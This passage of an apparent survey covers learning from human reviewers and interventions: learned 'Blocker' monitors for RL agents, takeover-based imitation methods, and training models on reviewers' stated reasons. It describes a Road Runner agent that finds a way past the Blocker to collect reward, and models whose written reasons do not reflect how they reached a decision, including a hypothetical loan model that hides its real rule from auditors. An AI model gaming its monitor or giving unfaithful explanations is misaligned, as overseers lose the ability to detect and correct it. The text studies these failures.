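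### A learned reviewer in Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, trained a model to replace the human reviewer. They worked with reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The agent normally learns to avoid a disastrous action only after trying it or a similar one, which is acceptable in a game but not near pedestrians.

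In the method used by Saunders and colleagues, a person watched the agent play a slowed-down game and saw each action before it took effect. If the action would cause a catastrophe, the person blocked it, a safe action replaced it, and the agent received a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker learned to imitate these decisions from a record of each situation, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it. The Blocker then took the person's place while the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours. Saunders and colleagues set its threshold for blocking low, favouring override recall over override precision, because a needless block did less harm than a missed catastrophe.

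Saunders and Sastry did the human reviewing themselves, for about 4 to 4.5 hours per game. They chose catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment without being good at the game.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
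| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents that received a large penalty for a catastrophe but were not blocked caused far fewer, but never stopped completely. In Pong, this was because new learning overwrote what the network had learned earlier. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3, so the Blocker had to stay in place permanently. The Blocker also worked on Pong agents with other designs, including one previously trained to seek out the catastrophe.

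Road Runner was harder because the agent could gain by dying. If it lost a life at the right moment, it repeated part of the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. But after 16 million frames, the agent began running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote to kill it. The corner looked different from the other positions, which is presumably why the Blocker failed to intervene, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

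Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labeling mistakes in the 20,000 training frames. After retraining, the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. So a few human errors mattered much more here than in Goldberg's study of clinical psychologists, where simple models averaged them out. An agent that earns reward from a catastrophe will keep trying variations until one gets past the Blocker, whereas Goldberg's patients did not react to the model.

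Saunders and colleagues also estimated the human time $C$ that such a Blocker needs:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person takes per observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophe. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the catastrophe, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had avoided it this well from the start, collecting the 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

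They estimated at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, because an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every kind of ledge. They concluded that their method, as it stood, would not scale to such games. Their proposed remedies included agents that look for catastrophes early in training and reviewers who explain why an action is catastrophic.

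### What a takeover can teach

The human-gated version of DAgger learns only from the human's corrections. Three later methods also learn from when the human takes over: Expert Intervention Learning (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, *Learning from Interventions*, 2020), RLIF (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) and MILE (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025).

| Method | The correction | The moments before it | Untouched stretches |
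|---|---|---|---|
| Human-gated DAgger | Copy it | Not used | Not used |
| Expert Intervention Learning | Copy it | Bad | Acceptable |
| RLIF | Use it as experience, without assuming it is good | Reward of −1 for the last step | Reward of 0 |
| MILE | Copy it | The reviewer expected the robot to do clearly worse than they would | The expected action did not seem bad enough to justify a takeover |

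A driving policy that learns only from corrections learns how to get back from the edge of the road but not to stay away from it. Spencer and colleagues therefore assign a cost to each action in each situation. Training pushes this cost below a fixed limit for stretches where the person doesn't intervene, and above it for the last stretch before a takeover, whose length the developer chooses. During the takeover, the person's action must have a lower cost than any alternative. In simulated and real driving tests with a human expert, the policy learned to avoid collisions from about a minute of human control.

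A stretch of driving without a takeover is weaker evidence than a demonstration. It shows only that the person found the driving good enough, and they might have taken a different line through a bend themselves.

RLIF doesn't require the human's correction to be good. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The policy should learn to avoid the situation that made braking necessary, not to copy the braking. They therefore give a reward of −1 to the step before each takeover and 0 to all others, and use reinforcement learning to train the policy to reduce takeovers. Because the penalty also lowers the value of earlier steps, the policy learns to avoid situations that lead to a takeover well before one becomes necessary. For example, if the method discounts future rewards by 5% a step, a situation that always leads to the penalty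 ten steps later has a value of about −0.6.

Most tests used simulated reviewers that judged the policy's actions well but often performed the task badly themselves. In one, a two-legged figure had to learn to walk with help from a reviewer whose own walking scored about 20% of a good walker's result. RLIF reached 103% of the good walker's result, compared with 12% for human-gated DAgger. RLIF reached only 19% when takeovers came at random moments, so it was learning mainly from when the reviewer chose to take over. A human operator supervised two further tasks on a real robot arm. After 20 minutes of training, the arm fitted a peg into a tight hole every time. In the other task, it unfolded a cloth 95% of the time.

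The reward depends on takeovers rather than errors, so a fault the reviewer can't see doesn't lower the policy's reward. Luo and colleagues found that results got worse as the simulated reviewer judged the policy's actions less accurately.

Whether a person steps in also depends on what they expect to happen and how much is at stake. Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot arm that moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. A person is more likely to intervene if the jar is made of glass than if it is plastic. For a given action $a_h$ that the person would take, their model says

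$$P(\text{takeover}) = \Phi\big(Q(s,a_h) - \mathbb{E}[Q(s,a_r)] - c\big).$$

$Q$ is the value of an action in situation $s$, and $a_r$ is what the person expects the robot to do, since they must decide before they see it. The effort of taking over is $c$, and $\Phi$ is an S-shaped function that turns the result into a probability. Suppose $c$ is 1 and the person's action is better by 2 with the glass jar and by 0.5 with the plastic one. The chances of a takeover are then 84% and 31%. If awkward controls raise $c$ to 3, the chance falls to 16% even for the glass jar, so we can infer little about the robot's performance from the absence of a takeover.

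During training, MILE adjusts the policy together with a second network that estimates what the person expects of the robot. MILE was best or tied for best on four simulated tasks, with only 15 practice runs each. However, the simulated reviewers in these tests used MILE's own formula to decide when to step in, which probably gave it an advantage over the other methods. Korkmaz and Bıyık also tested MILE on a real robot and in a study with human participants.

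### Late takeovers

All these methods depend on when the reviewer acts, and people often act late. They may be distracted or may wait to see whether the policy recovers by itself, and they may grow less watchful as it improves, as people do with approval prompts. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, model this as a limit on how much error the reviewer tolerates. Each step has a cost $c^*$, and the reviewer takes over when the costs in a recent window of $w$ steps add up to more than a threshold $\alpha$:

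$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i, a_i) > \alpha.$$

Suppose a car drifts another 10 cm from the centre of its lane at every step, and each step adds a penalty of 1 for every 10 cm the car is off centre. The penalties are 1, 2, 3 and so on, totalling 6 after three steps and 21 after six. An attentive reviewer whose threshold is a total of 5 takes over at the third step, when the car is 30 cm off centre. A distracted reviewer with a threshold of 20 takes over at the sixth, when it is 60 cm off. The later correction shows how to return from 60 cm but not how to stop the drift at 30 cm.

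Late takeovers also cause Expert Intervention Learning to mislabel steps. If it labels only the last two steps before the late takeover as bad, it treats the first four as acceptable, although the attentive reviewer would have stepped in at the third. If it labels the last 30 steps as bad, it penalises a long stretch of harmless driving.

Zhu and colleagues instead compare whole stretches. If a reviewer with a threshold of 20 took over after one stretch, its cost was more than 20. If a reviewer with a threshold of 5 did not take over after another, its cost was at most 5, so the first stretch must have been worse. If the reviewer with the threshold of 5 took over and the one with the threshold of 20 did not, either stretch could be worse, so the method draws no conclusion. From many pairs where the order is clear, the method learns a cost for each action, using the Bradley–Terry formula that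 other researchers apply to doctors' overrides. It then trains a policy to copy the corrections and keep the cost low everywhere else.

The method needs a rough estimate of how late each takeover was. In the simulated driving tests, the human supervisor chose one of four levels after each takeover, ranging from a minor mistake to a crash that had already happened or could no longer be prevented. The table gives the share of test drives that ended in a collision, off the road, or on the wrong side of the road.

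| Simulated road | With delay information | Human-gated DAgger | Expert Intervention Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 34% | 85% | 100% |
| Roundabout | 24% | 36% | 30% |
| Intersection | 40% | 45% | 44% |

On the highway, the cars also travelled almost twice as far as with human-gated DAgger, though slightly more slowly. At the intersection, the gain was small, and the share of completed turns was about the same for all methods. Other simulated cars often crashed there and blocked the road, which may have limited every method's results.

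Part of the highway result came from additional information. Zhu and colleagues also recorded drives without a supervisor and labelled the crashes automatically. Without these drives, the failure rate was 50%. When they replaced the supervisors' answers about delay with the level of delay planned for each drive, the rate was 58%. Both are still well below 85%. But the highway tests used more than 2,200 takeovers, which is a lot of work for a supervisor.

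One experiment measured the harm from delay directly, using a simulated humanoid robot. A computer program acted as the reviewer because people can't control such a body well enough. With the same amount of data in each case, human-gated DAgger scored 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average ones and 3,343 with long ones.

### Inconsistent timing

People's timing varies, so it is harder to correct for than a constant delay, which would be fairly easy. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of failing robots, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For the less consistent operator, 13% differed by more than 100 frames, or over three seconds. The operators were watching recordings, so their timing with a live robot might be different.

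RLIF treats each takeover as an exact signal and estimates one average value per action, while GAINS estimates the whole range of results an action might have. A robot earns 10 points for completing the task and loses 1 for the step before a takeover or for breaking a safety rule. Suppose one action leads to 10 points half the time and −1 otherwise, while another always leads to 4. The first has the higher average, 4.5, but GAINS compares actions by the average of their worst results, for instance the worst 70%. That average is about 2.1 for the first action and 4 for the second, so GAINS picks the second.

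On a simulated task of arranging boxes, GAINS succeeded 94% of the time, which Zhang and colleagues report as a 44% improvement over RLIF. On two easier tasks, a method that partly copies the corrections did about as well as GAINS. In the simulated tasks, people decided when to step in, but trained policies supplied the corrections. On two real robots, one picking up a spoon and the other inserting a USB plug, people decided when to step in and also made the corrections, and GAINS passed 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes.

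These results don't establish how much of the improvement comes from handling inconsistent timing, because GAINS also learns more strongly from rare successes. When Zhang and colleagues removed that feature on the box task, success fell by 30.7%, compared with 13.4% when they removed the cautious choice of actions.

### When the robot asks for help

A reviewer who has to watch constantly saves little time, so some methods let the robot request a takeover. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyDAgger*, found that the robot can ask too early. A robot had to open a drawer, take out an object lying in an unfamiliar position and put it down. An expert took over at one of six fixed points and finished the task, and each version of the policy learned from the same number of expert actions. The trained robot later succeeded 42% of the time when the expert had taken over immediately, compared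 with 78% when the expert had taken over at step 80. With early takeovers, much of the data showed the expert opening the drawer, which the robot could already do.

TimelyDAgger monitors the signals inside the robot's neural network and requests help when their difference from those in successful runs exceeds a threshold. It then uses the expert's first few actions to adjust the threshold for the next attempt. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the request came too late, and TimelyDAgger lowers the threshold. If the robot would have chosen nearly the same actions as the expert, the request probably came too early, and TimelyDAgger raises it.

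In simulations by Zhao and colleagues, TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate after training in 13 of 15 combinations of task and robot model. On one block-stacking task, it succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 29% for human-gated DAgger. A program supplied the corrections instead of a person, and a rule triggered the "human" takeovers in human-gated DAgger only after a failure. Those takeovers were late by design, so the comparison is weak evidence of how human-gated DAgger would perform with an attentive person. TimelyDAgger also did best on a real robot that plugged in a cable, though the published rates come from selected sequences of 30 trials per method.

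*UniIntervene++* (2026) gives more of the reviewer's job to a learned agent, which decides when to take over, what to do and when to return control. A person remains as the last safeguard. The better the agent works, the less often that person has to step in, so by Saunders and colleagues' formula, each new example of a human takeover takes longer to collect.

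## Learning from reviewers' stated reasons

Saunders and colleagues suggested that reviewers could save time by explaining why an action is catastrophic, because training a model might then take fewer examples. A reviewer's verdicts usually fit several explanations, so a model trained on verdicts alone may learn the wrong one. Stated reasons can narrow the possibilities, but only if they are the reviewer's real reasons.

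### Two refusals and three possible rules

Suppose reviewer 6 refuses two loans. One applicant is a freelance photographer whose debt repayments would take 45% of her income. The other is a self-employed plumber whose repayments would take 48%. She might be refusing everyone who is self-employed, everyone whose repayments exceed 40% of income, or only people to whom both apply. The three rules give the same verdict on the two files but not on later ones:

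| Applicant | Refuse the self-employed | Refuse if repayments exceed 40% | Refuse only if both apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographer, self-employed, 45% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Plumber, self-employed, 48% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Nurse, employed, 46% | Grant | Refuse | Grant |
| Gardener, self-employed, 15% | Refuse | Grant | Grant |

A model that follows any of these rules has a perfect agreement rate on the two refusals. If the reviewer wrote "repayments too high for her income" on the photographer's file, the rule about repayments becomes much more likely, and the model should refuse the nurse and accept the gardener. The note still leaves open whether the limit is 40% or 44%, and whether reviewer 6 would have accepted 45% from someone with a salary.

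More verdicts could also distinguish between the rules, but only if they included applicants like the nurse or the gardener. Such applicants are rare if most self-employed applicants in the deferral band also have heavy debts, and a short note may then be more informative than hundreds of extra verdicts.

### Similar results from different strategies

The same problem appears in experiments on how people choose. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) compared people and language models on a guessing game with four buttons. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player tries buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. Perfect play succeeds in 67.8% of games. People and the best language models both succeeded in about 61%.

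People lost 1.5 percentage points by trying the wrong buttons and 5.8 by drawing the wrong conclusion from what they saw. Models that reasoned at length lost an average of 5.1 points by trying the wrong buttons and 2.9 by drawing the wrong conclusion, so they chose worse evidence than people did but used it better.

Guiomar and colleagues also tested Centaur models, which other researchers had fine-tuned on records of human choices. These models performed near chance, no better than comparable models without that training. Their choices suggested that, unlike the human players, they failed to retain earlier evidence and made little use of the rest. They hadn't been trained on this game, so the result is evidence that training a model to copy human choices in some tasks doesn't teach it a human strategy for others. Training on choices from this game might have worked better.

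In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) tested whether spoken reasons help to identify a person's strategy. They had 72 people talk through their thinking while making 19 choices between gambles. A language model then wrote small programs that might explain each person's choices. The researchers scored these programs on 10 choices the model had not seen. In one condition the model saw only the person's other choices, and in the other it also saw what the person had said.

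Adding the spoken reasoning improved the average fit, although the fit improved for only 59.7% of participants. For 69.4% of participants, it also changed the type of strategy in the best program, often from comparing the two gambles directly to first calculating an overall value for each. Some of these changes may be noise, because the programs come from a random search and Xie and colleagues don't report how often rerunning it on the same choices changes the strategy type.

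### Training on the reason and then the verdict

To include a reason $r$ in behaviour cloning, a developer trains the model to write the reason first and then the decision $d$. For a file $x$, the penalty becomes

$$-\log p(r \mid x) \;-\; \log p(d \mid x, r).$$

The first term of the training loss is small when the model assigns high probability to the reviewer's reason given only the file. The second is small when the model assigns high probability to her verdict given that reason. A reason may be fifty words long and a verdict only one, so much of the training can go into matching the reason's wording. In use, the model has to write its own reason before it decides.

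In *CARF*, Agarwal, Visokay and colleagues (2026) tried this on a real screening job, in which experts selected papers for a review of how researchers establish causes of death. A language model read the titles and abstracts of 3,833 papers without seeing the experts' decisions, and wrote out its reasoning and a verdict for each. For the 1,346 papers on which the model and the experts disagreed, an expert explained what was wrong with the model's reasoning. These corrections are much like overrides with stated reasons. Agarwal and colleagues then trained three versions of a smaller model and tested them on 1,000 other papers, 166 of them suitable for the review.

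| What the smaller model trained on | Suitable papers found, of 166 | Unsuitable papers let through |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' decisions only | 151 | 106 |
| The larger model's reasoning and decisions | 160 | 325 |
| That reasoning, the experts' corrections and their decisions | 160 | 119 |

The model trained on uncorrected reasoning also learned the larger model's decisions, which were wrong by the experts' standard in 35% of cases, so its poor result is weak evidence about the value of the corrections. The fairer comparison is with the version trained only on decisions. With reasoning and corrections added, the model found nine more suitable papers and let through 13 more unsuitable ones. That is worthwhile in this job because staff can discard an unsuitable paper later but never see one the model rejected. But the margins of error overlap, and Agarwal and colleagues trained each version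 only once. Claude Sonnet 5, with no special training, found 153 suitable papers and let through 117 unsuitable ones.

Other kinds of reasons made models worse. Agarwal and colleagues first gave the larger model each expert's decision and asked it to write a justification, but training on these justifications reduced performance. They also describe Bio-SIEVE, an earlier project that used the brief reasons reviewers had recorded for excluding medical studies. The resulting model screened studies worse than one trained on decisions alone. Bio-SIEVE's developers attributed this partly to reasons that relied on the full paper, because the model could see only the abstract.

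The translator's loan would cause the same problem. Reviewer 6 wrote "Two-year contract signed" based on a phone call, so a model trained to produce that note from the translator's tax returns and debts would learn to report contracts without evidence.

Even when reasons improve the verdicts, the model may not have learned their content. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained models to rate conversations for naturalness, completeness and relevance. Training on ratings with explanations beat training on ratings alone for all three qualities on all six data sets. They then replaced the explanations for naturalness with random words from those explanations. In one version, which drew common words more often, the random words still produced about 20% to 60% of the improvement, depending on the test set. Shah and colleagues suggest that extra text keeps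 a model from fitting the training ratings too closely.

The real explanations still worked best, so their meaning mattered too. Explanations of 25 to 50 words helped about as much as longer ones, so busy reviewers may be able to keep theirs short. However, language models wrote all the explanations and supplied the training ratings, so the results may not hold for notes written by people.

### Rewriting expert reasoning in the model's own style

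Experts write for other people and leave out steps that a reader can fill in. A model that copies their solutions learns to skip those steps without being able to do them. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, propose a method called DAIL to avoid this. It uses three copies of the same model:

1. A "teacher" copy reads the problem and the expert's solution, and writes a full solution in its own style with the missing steps filled in.
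2. A "negative" copy sees the problem, the final answer and some intermediate results, but not the argument, so it tends to jump from one result to the next.
3. The "student" copy sees only the problem. Training moves its word probabilities towards the teacher's and slightly away from the negative copy's.

If $D$ measures how far one copy's probabilities are from another's, the student minimises

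$$D(\text{student}, \text{teacher}) - \gamma\, D(\text{student}, \text{negative})$$

over the words of the rewritten solutions. Mendes and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.1. The subtraction is there because the teacher also knows the answer and sometimes forces its argument to fit.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 417 competition problems that the model had failed to solve in 32 attempts each. The table shows the share of new problems it solved in a single attempt, and the share it solved at least once in 128 attempts.

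| Test | One attempt, before and after | 128 attempts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 9.8%, 8.8% | 51.7%, 63.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 4.1%, 4.3% | 41.0%, 46.0% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 6.8%, 6.4% | 33.5%, 37.8% |

Training the model to copy the experts' solutions directly made it perform worse than it did with no training, as did training it on solutions it had worked out backwards from the final answer. Both direct copying and ordinary training on the rewritten solutions gave high scores on the training problems, so those models had learned shortcuts that didn't carry over to new problems. Mendes and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which direct copying severely damaged the performance of models built to reason at length. DAIL improved two such models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, using 669 olympiad proofs, and they then needed about half as much text to do as well as before.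 It didn't help Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is much weaker at mathematics.

These gains are less useful for a learned reviewer than they look. Someone can check 128 answers to a mathematics problem and keep the correct one, but a lender needs one verdict and usually can't check it for months. With one attempt, DAIL made almost no difference to Qwen2.5. On a set of difficult health questions, its overall score stayed at 0.16.

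Rewriting also adds reasoning that the expert may never have done. From "Two-year contract signed", a model could write that the contract covers 24 of the loan's 36 months and that the remaining risk is therefore acceptable. Reviewer 6 may not have compared the two periods, even though the explanation sounds sensible. If the model fills such a gap wrongly, it misrepresents the reviewer, and the error is harder for others to find than a mistake in a proof.

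*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) uses expert reasons as temporary hints instead. The model first tries a problem without hints. If every attempt fails, it gets part of the expert's solution in the next round, and more if it keeps failing. Training keeps a hinted answer only if it scores higher than all the unhinted ones, and teaches the model to give that answer without the hint. The method needs an automatic score for each answer. A lender could score answers by whether they agree with the reviewer's verdict, but a model can reach that verdict using the wrong rule.

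### Inferring reasons from silent experts

Most review records have no useful reasons to rewrite. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, infer the reasoning from the expert's actions alone. The model sees a situation and what the expert did, and writes eight possible explanations. The method then measures how much each explanation $z$ helps the model to predict the expert's action $y$ in situation $x$:

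$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid x, z) - \log p(y \mid x).$$

If the model assigns a refusal a 40% chance without an explanation and an 80% chance with one, $\Delta$ is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the explanation lowers the chance to 30%, $\Delta$ is negative and the method discards the explanation. The model then trains on the best two explanations for each situation, followed by the expert's action. This process repeats for up to three rounds.

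The experts were software rather than people. In card and dice games, they were programs that calculate near-optimal strategies. In a simulated cube-stacking task, the expert actions came from successful runs by leading language models. Yang and colleagues compared LeAct with cloning the actions alone and with "expert iteration", in which the model reasons without seeing the expert's action and keeps the attempts whose final action is closest to the expert's. For the two poker games, the table shows how far the model's strategy was from the expert's in situations it had not trained on, so lower is better. For cube stacking, it shows the share of cubes placed correctly on new tasks.

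| Training method | Small poker game, new card ranks | Large poker game | Cube stacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 2.110 | 0.0145 | 40% |
| Expert iteration | 2.071 | 0.0053 | 44% |
| LeAct | 0.716 | 0.0019 | 58% |

Choosing explanations at random instead of by $\Delta$ removed the advantage. Selecting by $\Delta$ may be why explanations written with the answer in view helped here but did harm in Agarwal and colleagues' work. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) found that models' reasons had much the same meaning whether or not the models knew the verdict beforehand, which is somewhat reassuring. But it compared only cases in which the model could reach the right verdict unaided, and a model is more likely to invent a reason when it can't.

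LeAct finds explanations that help the model predict the expert's decision, which may not be the expert's own reasons. On the photographer's file, "she is self-employed" and "her repayments are too high" could both raise the model's probability of a refusal, so both could pass the test. The method would then train the model on whichever explanation raised it more, even if that was the wrong one.

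Asking experts for their reasons is more direct. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), experts label and explain cases where language models disagree, and a language model uses their answers to revise the written labelling rules. Reviewers can read the revised rules and object to them before anyone applies them.

### Better decisions, worse reasoning

Training on verdicts can damage a model's existing ability to reason. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studies an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. It should speak at about 13% of these points, for instance to correct a false claim. The model is Qwen3-8B, which can answer directly or reason first. The paper reports macro-F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and weight speaking and silence equally.

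| Qwen3-8B | Answers directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.096 | 0.536 |
| After training on decisions alone | 0.620 | 0.367 |

The trained model made the best decisions when it answered directly. It missed 7.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, compared with 57.9% for the untrained model with reasoning. But a direct answer gives an auditor no reasoning to read, and when the trained model did reason, it made worse decisions than before training. An auditor who switched reasoning on would be examining different behaviour from the deployed system's.

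After the same training, the larger Qwen3-30B also scored lower with reasoning (0.562) than with direct answers (0.713). However, its score with reasoning had risen from 0.494 before training, so the damage may depend on the model.

Mendi and Bent tried to get both good decisions and readable reasoning from a model. In one attempt, they kept the model's own reasoning in the training examples but applied the penalty only to the final decision. The model still reasoned but didn't improve, probably because they used only examples it already got right. Reinforcement learning made no clear difference either. All the conversations were synthetic, and the main comparison used 400 decision points.

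### Reasons that did not drive the decision

The main objection to training on reasons is that people often don't know, or don't say, why they made a decision. Reviewer 3 distrusts freelance income but might write "repayments too high" because it sounds more respectable. An expert may also repeat an AI agent's argument as if it were their own. People can also misdescribe their reasoning honestly. Goldberg's psychologists believed that the diagnosis required reading the scores as a pattern, yet a simple weighted sum predicted their ratings well.

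A model trained on reviewer 3's files could learn to refuse freelancers and cite their repayments as the reason. It would match the reviewer's verdicts and stated reasons, and an auditor reading its explanations would find no mention of freelance work.

Models can also explain decisions they have already made. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted models after each sentence of reasoning and made them answer. Qwen3-4B changed its answer during the reasoning in only 32% of queries. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens (words or parts of words) on average. The answer almost never changed when the task was to choose a software tool, which is close to what AI agents do. Some of the later text may still be useful checking, since stopping early reduced accuracy by about 2%.

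Mendi and Bent found a different pattern in the untrained Qwen3-8B. They trained simple classifiers to predict the model's decision from its internal activity. Before the model began to reason, these classifiers did barely better than ones that used only the conversation's text, but after it had finished, they were almost always right. In this task, the model seems to have reached its decision while reasoning. Whether a model's reasoning matters to its decision therefore has to be tested for each model and task.

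### Testing whether a reason is true

The easiest check is whether a reason supports the verdict it comes with. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) is a benchmark for models that judge other models' answers. Human readers could work out the verdict from 99% of the reasons in its small, human-written control set. The benchmark scores this consistency separately from agreement with human verdicts, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

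Experts can also judge the quality of the reasons. In *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a test of decisions that follow written rules, experts rated 380 of 720 model-written justifications as incomplete. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), lawyers examined passages that software had selected to explain a model's predictions of human rights judgments, and found much of the information only weakly relevant to the outcome. But a reason can be consistent, complete and relevant without having caused the decision.

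A better test uses cases on which the candidate rules disagree. Suppose the rules "refuse the self-employed" and "refuse if repayments exceed 40%" give the same verdict on 950 of 1,000 files, and the reviewer follows the repayment rule. A model that follows the self-employment rule would agree with her on 95% of the files but on none of the 50 where the rules differ. The lender can find those 50 files by running both rules over its records, and the reviewer could decide them in about 17 hours.

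If such files are too rare, the lender can make them by editing a real one. It then runs the model on the edited files and gives them to the reviewer as a marked exercise, mixed with other files so that she doesn't recognise the original.

| Edit to the photographer's file | If repayments caused the refusal | If self-employment caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce her debts so that repayments take 15% of income | Grant | Refuse |
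| Make her an employee with the same income | Refuse | Grant |
| Change the name of her bank | Refuse | Refuse |

If the verdict stays the same when the lender changes only the debts or only the employment, either may have been enough for a refusal on its own, so the lender should also try changing both at once. The edits have to be realistic, because an odd combination of facts, rather than the fact under test, may change the verdict.

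*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) shows that editing records can expose a weakness that an ordinary test on held-out records would miss. Its models had to find the step at which an AI agent's task went wrong. After training on labelled records, they found the labelled step in 310 or 311 of 311 held-out records. Their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when an edit continued the task but left the faulty step in place. Before training, the larger of the two models was right only about half the time, but the same edit hardly affected the grounds for its answers and lowered its accuracy by only 4.5 points.

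A developer can also edit the model's reasoning instead of the case. Mendi and Bent compared two such edits and found that the content of the reasoning had a modest influence on the model's decisions. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so much of the effect came from disrupting the format.

Very little of this evidence comes from real review queues. Agarwal and colleagues came closest, but they studied experts selecting research papers and didn't test whether editing a paper's abstract changed the verdict as the stated reasons implied. None of these studies trained a model on the reasons loan officers or doctors gave for real overrides. Records for such a study are also scarce, since doctors at the two Saudi hospitals almost never explained an override in their own words.

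## Learning from few and disagreeing reviewers

Overrides are scarce even when nobody asks reviewers for a reason. The lender has only 100, about ten per reviewer. If it keeps 20 for testing, it has 80 left for training, and both sets are very small.

Suppose a learned reviewer reproduces 18 of the 20 test overrides. Its estimated override recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 97%. A model that misses three overrides in ten on average would still reproduce at least 18 of 20 about once in 28 tests. Estimates for a single reviewer are too imprecise to be useful. If a model reproduces eight of her ten overrides, the 95% interval for its recall runs from 49% to 94%.

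A record with no serious errors is also weak evidence that such errors are rare, unless it covers many cases. If a model makes a serious error at rate $p$, the chance that it makes none in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. So after 100 cases without a serious error, the true rate may still be 3%, or about 30 serious errors in the lender's 1,000 deferred files. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a serious error.

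The lender could train on all ten reviewers' overrides as if one person had made them. This helps if the reviewers decide alike, but otherwise the model learns a mix of reviewer 3's distrust of freelancers and reviewer 6's willingness to make phone calls.

### Filling in decisions that nobody made

To supply the expert decisions that a routing rule needs for training, Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, have a model guess the missing ones:

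1. A neural network trains on the ground truth and learns to describe each image by a list of features.
2. A small second model studies the few images that the expert labelled and learns to predict whether the expert would be right.
3. For every other image, the program writes in an artificial decision. This is the correct answer if the second model expects the expert to be right, and a random wrong answer otherwise.

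With six expert labels per class, the resulting systems reached about 99% of the accuracy they had with a full set of labels. This required 120 labels from simulated experts for photographs in 20 classes, and 12 labels for chest X-rays from a real radiologist, who judged whether a cloudy patch was visible in the lungs.

In the X-ray experiment, the score for predicting when the radiologist was right was about the same with 8 labels (92.3) as with 500 (92.0), so the model may have learned little more than that this radiologist is usually right. The method also can't produce a learned reviewer, because it predicts only whether the expert will be right. Turning that prediction into "grant" or "decline" requires the correct answer, which the lender doesn't have when a new file arrives.

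A wrong guess in step 3 goes into the training data as if it were the expert's own decision. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) instead treats each missing decision as a hidden variable. If the current model of reviewer 3 gives a 70% chance of "decline" on a file that reviewer 3 never saw, training starts from 70% "decline" and 30% "grant" and revises the split as the models improve. Each reviewer has a separate model, and all the models are trained together with the routing rule.

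Nguyen and colleagues tested this by deleting expert labels at random. The table gives accuracy averaged over every possible division of work between the model and the experts.

| Images | Experts | No labels missing | 70% missing, gaps ignored | 70% missing, best guessing method | 70% missing, hidden variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 2, simulated | 75.4 | 67.7 | 66.5 | 71.2 |
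| Colon tissue | 2 pathologists | 89.5 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| Mouse bone | 8 annotators | 79.6 | 81.3 | 82.6 | 83.1 |

The hidden-variable method did best in each row, though only slightly on the medical images. Oddly, deleting labels improved the results in the mouse-bone row. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this mainly to annotators whose accuracy differed between the training and test images, so that a rule trained on complete labels could favour the wrong annotator.

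For both medical datasets, the "ground truth" was the majority vote of the experts, which overstates their accuracy. If three people are each right 80% of the time and err independently, each agrees with the majority 84% of the time, because their own vote counts towards it. Nguyen and colleagues also deleted labels at random, whereas a lender's routing rule determines which files lack a human decision.

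### Borrowing from other reviewers

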